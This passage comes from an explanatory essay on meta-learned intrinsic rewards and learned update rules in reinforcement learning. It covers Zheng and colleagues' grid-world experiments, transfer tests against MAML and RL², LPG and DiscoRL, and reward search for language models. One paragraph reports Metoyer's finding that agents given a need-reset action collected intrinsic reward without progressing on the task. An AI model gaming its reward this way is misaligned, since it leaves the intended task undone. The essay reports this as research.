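The lifetime value function accounts for later rewards, but it does not restore the part of $\nabla_\eta\theta_t$ that truncation removes. An intrinsic reward may change the policy in ways that matter only after many more updates, and the truncated gradient omits that effect.

A short look-ahead can be badly misleading. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) used gradients to tune the learning rate of neural networks in supervised learning. Even when they looked 100 steps ahead, the resulting rates were too small by several orders of magnitude. A small rate reduces the error immediately by dampening noise, but it slows later progress. Rewards may be less vulnerable to this bias than learning rates. *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* (2021) notes that researchers have seen it mainly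 when tuning settings such as the learning rate, and that several projects that learned richer structures did not observe a significant bias.

Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, measured the bias of meta-gradient estimates in reinforcement learning on a problem small enough to compute the true meta-gradient. Longer windows usually reduced the bias but greatly increased the variance. The unbiased estimate had several orders of magnitude more variance than the estimate from a single update. In a grid world where two objects swapped rewards every 6,400 steps, the length of the window largely determined how good the meta-learned solution was. Vuorio and colleagues concluded that none of the estimators they tested was good enough to train complex learned components on complicated problems.

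They also noted that most meta-gradient methods, including LIRPG, don't credit an early policy for the reward its experience allows later policies to earn. The 2020 objective does, because it weights each action by all the extrinsic reward that follows, including reward from later episodes.

The choice of value function matters too. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, studied methods that learn the discount and then evaluate the result with the agent's own value network. That network predicts return under the learned discount, which is usually lower than the outer objective's discount, and the mismatch can favour short-sighted policies. Using a separate value function for the outer objective removed the problem. Zheng and colleagues already had one. Their lifetime value function predicts extrinsic reward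 with a discount of 0.99, while the agent's own value network predicts intrinsic reward with a discount of 0.9.

Researchers are still working on the error that truncation causes. Zhang, Mountain and colleagues (2026), in *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation*, found that this error shrinks slowly unless the window covers nearly all the updates, and they proposed a more accurate estimator. They were learning a network's starting parameters, which act only at the beginning of training. A reward acts at every update, so a short window captures more of its influence. According to *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026), researchers who train neural networks to act as optimisers have largely replaced backpropagation over long runs with evolution strategies, which perturb the parameters at random and compare the outcomes. When Vuorio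 and colleagues tried evolution strategies in their grid world, the method learned quickly at first but then drifted away from the good solution it had found.

### Four grid worlds

Zheng and colleagues built four task distributions, each with a regularity that a reward could exploit:

| World | What varies | Step limit per episode | Episodes per lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Location of a hidden goal, new each lifetime | 100 | 200 |
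| Random ABC | Values of three objects, new each lifetime | 10 | 50 |
| Key-Box | Values of three locked boxes, new each lifetime; all positions, new each episode | 100 | 5,000 |
| Non-stationary ABC | Values of two objects, swapped every 250 episodes | 10 | 1,000 |

After training a reward network, they froze it and used it to train new agents from scratch, which the 2018 paper had not done. For comparison, they trained agents on extrinsic reward alone, with either the episode return or the lifetime return as the objective. They also trained agents with a count-based bonus for rarely visited states, and others with ICM, a curiosity bonus based on how badly the agent predicts the consequences of its actions. The learning curves average 30 runs.

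In Empty Rooms, the agent starts in the top-left of four rooms and has to find the goal, a single rewarding cell that it cannot see. Agents with the learned reward found and used the goal more efficiently than agents with extrinsic reward or the count-based bonus. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it reached the goal, and then to go straight back there, because each lifetime had only one goal. The count-based and ICM bonuses kept drawing the agent elsewhere after it had found the goal.

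Random ABC is a single 5 × 5 room with three objects, A, B and C, and an episode ends when the agent reaches one of them. At the start of each lifetime, the simulator draws A's value between −1 and 1, B's between −0.5 and 0, and C's between 0 and 0.5. The best plan is to try A and C once each, never touch B, and then keep choosing the better one. Agents with the learned reward came close to a hand-written version of this plan.

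Zheng and colleagues illustrate the learned reward with a lifetime in which A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. In the first episode, the intrinsic reward favoured going to A. In the second, it favoured C if the agent had tried A, and A if the agent had tried C. From the third episode on, it favoured A, the better object, whichever the agent had tried first. Going to B brought a negative intrinsic reward throughout. The reward for going to C therefore depended on earlier episodes, which would be impossible if it were based only on the current state.

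Key-Box adds a key that the agent must fetch before it can open a box. The key gives no extrinsic reward, and because everything is in a new place each episode, there are more than 3 billion possible states. Agents trained on extrinsic reward never learned to open a box. Agents trained on the learned reward explored close to optimally, because the reward network had encoded the need to fetch the key first.

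In the Boxes experiment, only the agent's value table stored information specific to the current environment. Here the reward network's memory also stores some of that information, such as which box is best in the current lifetime. The network's parameters store what is true in every lifetime, such as the need for a key.

In Non-stationary ABC, B is always worth −0.5. One of A and C is worth 1 and the other −1, and they swap values every 250 episodes. Agents with the learned reward recovered from a swap faster than the others. In the lifetime that Zheng and colleagues plotted, the intrinsic reward turned negative a few episodes before the swap at episode 500. This made the policy more random, and so easier to change when the values swapped.

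This helps because a policy gradient changes a less certain policy faster. With two actions, it shifts the agent's preference at a speed proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the favoured action. This product is about 0.01 at $p=0.99$ and 0.16 at $p=0.8$, so the less certain policy starts to change 16 times as fast. The agent gives up some reward in the last episodes before the swap and gains it back afterwards. The strategy depends on the swaps coming at the same points in every lifetime, which allowed the reward network to learn their timing.

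None of the comparison agents carried anything over from one lifetime to the next, whereas the learned reward was trained over thousands of lifetimes in the same world. Its better performance shows that it had stored something useful, but not that it is a better way to explore an unfamiliar task. A fairer test would compare it with methods that also learn from many lifetimes but pass on a policy, such as RL² and MAML.

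### Which changes mattered

Zheng and colleagues then removed the new parts one at a time. A reward network that was given only the current step did much worse in all four worlds. This is expected, because a good reward in each world depends on what happened earlier, such as which cells the agent has visited or what an object turned out to be worth.

Replacing the lifetime objective with an episodic one hurt performance in Random ABC, Key-Box and Non-stationary ABC. In Random ABC, for example, A is worth 0 on average and C is worth 0.25, so trying A instead of C lowers the expected return for that episode by 0.25. An episodic meta-gradient therefore pushes the reward away from A. But an agent that knows both values can choose the better object, which is worth about 0.40 on average. Over 50 episodes, trying each object once and then keeping to the better one yields about 19, against 12.5 for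 always choosing C. On average, the agent recovers the loss from trying A within two further episodes, but an episodic objective doesn't include those later returns.

In Empty Rooms the lifetime objective brought no such benefit, probably because the agent doesn't have to give up reward in the current episode to explore. It has to search for the goal to get any reward, and finding the goal brings reward within the same episode.

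### In what sense curiosity emerged

Zheng and colleagues conclude that curiosity "emerged" where it was effective for the tasks. The word is fair in the sense that nobody had written a novelty bonus into the reward network, which started with random parameters and was trained only to increase extrinsic return.

In Random ABC, the learned reward encouraged agents to seek only useful information. B's value was also new in every lifetime, so an ordinary novelty bonus would reward the agent for finding it out. The learned reward instead steered agents away from B, because B was never worth more than C and knowing its exact value could not improve any decision.

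The researchers had also designed each world so that some form of exploration or foresight would help the agent. The experiments show that gradient ascent can find such a strategy and store it in a reward, but they provide little evidence about how often curiosity would arise in tasks not designed to elicit it.

The evidence for what the network learned is largely pictures of its output in a handful of lifetimes, and these can fit more than one explanation. The floor plan and starting point in Empty Rooms never changed, so a network that had memorised a good tour of those four rooms would produce much the same pictures as one that had learned to value unvisited places in general. Testing on a new floor plan would distinguish these explanations, but Zheng and colleagues did not try one. In the slides for their conference talk, they list the use of "toy domains" as a limitation.

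The closest follow-up, *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024), switched to simulated robot arms. It also trained a recurrent reward network over many lifetimes, but without meta-gradients. Instead, it treated the network as a reinforcement learning agent whose actions are the rewards it outputs. This avoids differentiating through policy updates, though the learning signal may be noisier.

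Each arm had only 4,000 steps to learn a task such as pressing a button or closing a door. Agents with the learned reward succeeded more often than agents trained on a detailed hand-designed reward. The network had access to that detailed reward during its own training, but at test time it received only a success-or-failure signal. The advantage held when the button or door was in a new position. When Pappalardo and colleagues trained a network on ten kinds of task and tested it on five others, the network still helped new agents improve, but success rates were considerably lower than on the training tasks.

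A reward found by search can also fail when agents encounter something that was absent during the search. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for rewards built from four "needs", which the agent relieves by seeing new views, picking things up, dropping them, and opening or closing doors and boxes. The selected reward helped agents learn a grid-world task in which they fetch a key and unlock a door. Metoyer then gave new agents an extra action that reset all the needs at once and delivered the corresponding reward. With this action available, the average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below that of agents with no intrinsic reward.

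## Carrying the learned reward to new actions and new learning algorithms

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues tested their learned reward under milder changes than Metoyer's. They gave the trained network to agents with different actions and to agents that learned by a different algorithm, and it helped both.

### "What" and "how"

Zheng and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing "how" to behave, which a policy stores as the action to take in each state, from "what" to strive for, which a reward stores as the outcomes worth reaching. With a reward, the agent has to work out the steps to those outcomes itself.

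A transferred policy affects behaviour from the first step, whereas a transferred reward has no effect until the agent learns from it. However, the reward is less tied to any one agent. An agent with different actions can learn its own way to reach the same outcome, and any algorithm that maximises reward can use the same signal. Zheng and colleagues therefore expect rewards to generalise better than policies when the environment's dynamics or the learner change. They say they are not trying to show that rewards are the better place to store knowledge, since the best place probably depends on the task.

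The argument assumes that the same outcomes are still worth reaching after the change, and that the reward depends on outcomes instead of actions. LIRPG's reward network violates the second assumption because it scores each action separately. If someone swapped the agent's left and right controls, that network would reward the wrong moves.

### Two ways to transfer a policy

The researchers compared their reward with two methods that also learn from many tasks but pass on a policy. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, which learns a starting policy that adapts to a new task in a few updates. If $J_i$ is the expected return on task $i$, the one-update version chooses the starting parameters $\theta$ to maximize the return after the update:

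$$\max_\theta\sum_i J_i(\theta'_i),\qquad \theta'_i=\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta J_i(\theta)$$

For each task, the algorithm plays some episodes with $\theta$, takes a policy gradient step to $\theta'_i$, and plays more episodes to see how well the updated policy does. It then improves $\theta$ by differentiating through the update:

$$\nabla_\theta J_i(\theta'_i)=\big(I+\alpha\nabla^2_\theta J_i(\theta)\big)\,\nabla_{\theta'_i}J_i(\theta'_i)$$

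This is the chain rule behind the learned reward, applied to the policy's starting point instead of to the reward.

RL² (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) adapts to a new task without changing any parameters. Its policy is a recurrent network that receives each observation together with the previous action, the reward and an end-of-episode signal. The network keeps its memory from one episode to the next and clears it only when the task changes. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly trains the network's weights to maximize total reward over all the episodes of a task. As the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this objective implicitly requires the agent to explore a new task quickly so that it can earn more reward in later episodes.

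Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" with unknown chances of giving a reward. With 10 arms and 100 choices, RL² earned an average total reward of 83.5, against 82.8 for the Gittins index, a strong hand-designed method. With 50 arms and 500 choices, RL² earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to imitate its choices, so the shortfall came from the slow outer training.

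Zheng and colleagues point out that their method is a special case of RL². The policy parameters $\theta$ are the memory, policy gradient is the rule for updating it, and the reward parameters $\eta$ are the slowly trained weights. RL² can learn any way of updating its memory, while the reward method is restricted to policy gradient. But with the reward method, the designer can detach the reward from the policy and give it to a different agent.

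### The transfer tests

On unchanged tasks, RL² performed best. Both MAML and RL² did well from the start because they had already learned to move around the grid and reach objects. Agents with the learned reward began with random policies but overtook MAML and ended close to RL².

The researchers then changed the agent in Random ABC, the small room with three objects of uncertain value. In one test, they swapped left with right and up with down. New agents still learned well from the reward, while MAML and RL² did poorly because their policies relied on the old meanings of the actions. In another, they added four diagonal moves. The reward was again useful, but a policy trained to choose among the original four actions has no output for the new ones.

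In the last test, Zheng and colleagues changed the learning algorithm. They had trained the reward network with actor-critic agents, which combine a policy with a value network. They then used the same reward to train Q-learning agents, which choose actions by their estimated values, and found that it helped these agents too. There is no obvious way to make this transfer with MAML or RL².

### What the tests support

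The paper's abstract describes this as generalising to "changes in the dynamics of the environment". Reversing the controls formally changes the dynamics, since each action now leads somewhere else, but the agent can still reach the same neighbouring squares in one step, and the same objects are worth reaching. Moving the walls or making the floor slippery would be a harder test, because it could change which objects the agent can reach within an episode's ten steps.

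If the reward ignores actions, success with reversed controls is also to be expected. A randomly initialised policy has no prior association between an action's label and its effect, so swapping the labels gives a new agent an equivalent learning problem, which it should solve equally fast on average.

The test is informative mainly because the reward network's input includes the agent's past actions, so the network could have learned to depend on them. The result suggests that it did not. Zheng and colleagues attribute the transfer to the network rewarding changes of state instead of actions. In a grid world, a change of square already shows which way the agent moved, so the action adds little information. A robot might reach the same position gently or violently, and a reward that must distinguish the two may depend more on the actions and transfer less well.

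The failures of RL² and MAML are also less general than they look. RL² learns to adapt to what varies among its training tasks, and the controls never varied in these tasks. If they had, an RL² agent might have learned to test them first. MAML can keep updating its policy, but policy gradient is slow to change a policy that strongly favors certain actions. If the policy learned those preferences under different controls, it may be a worse starting point than a random one.

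Adding diagonal moves gave agents shorter routes to squares they could already reach. Metoyer's extra action was more damaging because it let agents collect the intrinsic reward without making any progress on the task. A learned reward that still works when one action is added may therefore fail when a different one is added.

The Q-learning test compared Q-learners trained on the learned reward with Q-learners trained on extrinsic reward. The test shows that the learned reward is useful to a second kind of learner, but not that it is the best reward for that learner. The optimal reward depends on the agent, so a reward network trained with Q-learners from the start might have done better.

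### Learning the update rule

A learned reward still relies on a human-designed algorithm. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for learning the algorithm's update rule itself. Singh and several others from the reward paper were co-authors.

In their method, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the agent outputs a policy and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers for each state. The researchers do not specify what these numbers should predict. A recurrent network reads the agent's recent experience backwards and outputs two quantities: $\hat\pi$, which sets how much to raise or lower the probability of the action taken, and $\hat y$, a target for the predictions. The agent then updates its parameters:

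$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\alpha_y\nabla_\theta D_{KL}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\big]$$

Here $D_{KL}$ measures how far the predictions are from their target, and $\alpha_y$ sets the weight of that term. An ordinary policy gradient uses the hand-written return $G_t$ where LPG uses the learned $\hat\pi$. LPG's update rule is trained by meta-gradient to maximize the agent's extrinsic return at the end of its lifetime. The reward network of the same year was trained to maximize reward over the whole lifetime, including reward the agent received while learning.

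The rule's inputs are rewards, episode endings, the discount, the agent's predictions and the probability of the chosen action. They do not include the observation or which action the agent chose, so the rule can train an agent with any kind of observation and any number of actions. The reward network, by contrast, needs states in the format of its own grid world. But because the rule does not receive observations, it has no direct way to store a fact such as "a key opens the boxes".

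The researchers trained LPG on 15 simple environments, mostly small grid worlds and chains of states with delayed rewards. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports that LPG beat A2C on most of them. A version that used ordinary value functions in place of the learned predictions did much worse. The 30 predictions contained almost enough information to recover the true values of states at several discount factors, though training did not require this.

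LPG then trained agents on Atari games, which it had not been trained on. The agents exceeded human scores on 14 games but performed worse than A2C overall. Performance on Atari improved quickly as the researchers added training environments, which suggested that a broader set might yield a stronger general rule.

Others in the group learned an update rule during a single training run, as LIRPG had learned a reward. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, also from 2020, Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues trained a network to output the target toward which an agent's value forecasts and policy are updated. Across 57 Atari games, the agent's median score rose more slowly at first than that of IMPALA, a strong actor-critic agent, but eventually passed it.

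### DiscoRL

The group's larger attempt to learn a general rule appeared in *Nature* in 2025. The project page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), describes a "meta-network" that defines the loss function for an agent's policy and predictions. The network's parameters start out random, so its first updates are useless. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns from this shared network, and meta-gradients adjust the network to improve the agents' performance. As with LPG, extrinsic reward is an input to the learned rule, and some of the agent's predictions have no preset meaning.

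The researchers trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. It reached an interquartile mean (the average over the middle half of scores) of 13.86 on those games and outperformed earlier hand-designed rules, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). They used the fixed rule to train new agents on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks. They then produced a stronger rule, Disco103, by adding both sets to the training environments. Both rules also worked well for training agents on games that neither rule had been trained on, including Crafter and NetHack.

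The DiscoRL rules transferred across much larger changes than reversed controls in a 5 × 5 room. They worked in environments with very different observations and actions, and for agents with many more parameters than those used in training. The learned predictions contained information about upcoming events, such as large rewards and changes in how random the policy would be. Unlike the 2020 reward, which captured what was worth doing in one environment, the DiscoRL rules captured something about how to learn in many.

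That breadth took a great deal of computation. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, notes that the discovery of Disco103 used 2,048 specialised processor cores for 60 hours. Gaspard trained a new rule of the same design on a much smaller budget, using 16 games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks, then tested it on six familiar tasks. For comparison, he also ran the untrained rule, the published Disco103, and DQN, a standard deep Q-learning algorithm. Each score is the average for five agents after 4 million steps:

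| Task | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −227.1 | −97.2 | −82.5 |
| LunarLander | −184.6 | 47.4 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 178.1 | 219.8 | 297.1 |
| Qbert | 160.8 | 281.9 | 873.6 | 409.0 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 189.5 | 440.5 | 388.5 |

Some of what the rule learned from random games therefore carried over to tasks made by people, but the rule did worse than DQN, a simple, older algorithm, on all six. Disco103 beat DQN on only two, and its lead on Seaquest is small compared with the variation between agents. The conditions were very different from those in which DeepMind had discovered Disco103. Gaspard's agents were small networks that took state vectors or the game's memory as input instead of images, and they trained for 4 million steps instead of at least 20 million.

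Training with a teammate poses another difficulty, because the environment changes as the teammate learns. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained agents with Disco103 in cooperative tasks. In short runs of a navigation task, the team's return rose by 1.07. When they paired the trained agent with its partner's untrained policy, the return was 0.12 lower than before training, so the improvement came from the partner's learning and the pair's adaptation to each other.

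In the cooking game Overcooked, Disco103 agents did better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with MAPPO, a hand-designed multi-agent algorithm. Disco103 agents earned 9.96 on average with these partners and MAPPO agents earned 2.99, although MAPPO agents earned 18.49 with the partners they had trained with.

None of these experiments compares a learned reward with a learned update rule on the same tasks. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe lack of comparisons between ways of learning such algorithms.

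### Learned rewards for language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of language models, where the choice of reward also matters. A meta-gradient would have to pass through updates to a very large network. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the nested problem computationally expensive for such models and alternates between improving the reward and training the model on it. In its densest form, the reward scores every token (a word or fragment of a word). The method infers the reward from experts' worked examples to recover what good reasoning looks like, rather than to solve the optimal reward problem.

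Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) come closer to that problem in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, using search instead of gradients. They had one language model, Kimi K2, write reward functions as short Python programs. They added each function to three fixed rewards for format and correct answers, then used the combined reward to train a fresh copy of a second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for 500 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After each round, Kimi K2 received a ranking of the results and wrote ten more programs. This resembles the search in Boxes, but with 50 candidates instead of 54,000.

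The model trained with only the three fixed rewards had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.609. Adding the best single reward raised the score to 0.787, and adding the best combination raised it to 0.795. Adding five rewards drawn at random reduced it to 0.047, so a poorly chosen mixture can ruin training even when it includes a reward for correct answers.

Ahmadi and colleagues take the collapse of the random mixture as evidence that feeding the rankings back to Kimi K2 drove the gain. The collapse shows that selecting good rewards matters, but the random set came from the same search, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the feedback. The change between rounds is more direct evidence, and it was modest. The average candidate's score rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the fifth. The researchers also ranked candidates on the same 1,319 test questions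 used for the final scores, so the winning rewards probably look somewhat better than they would on new problems.
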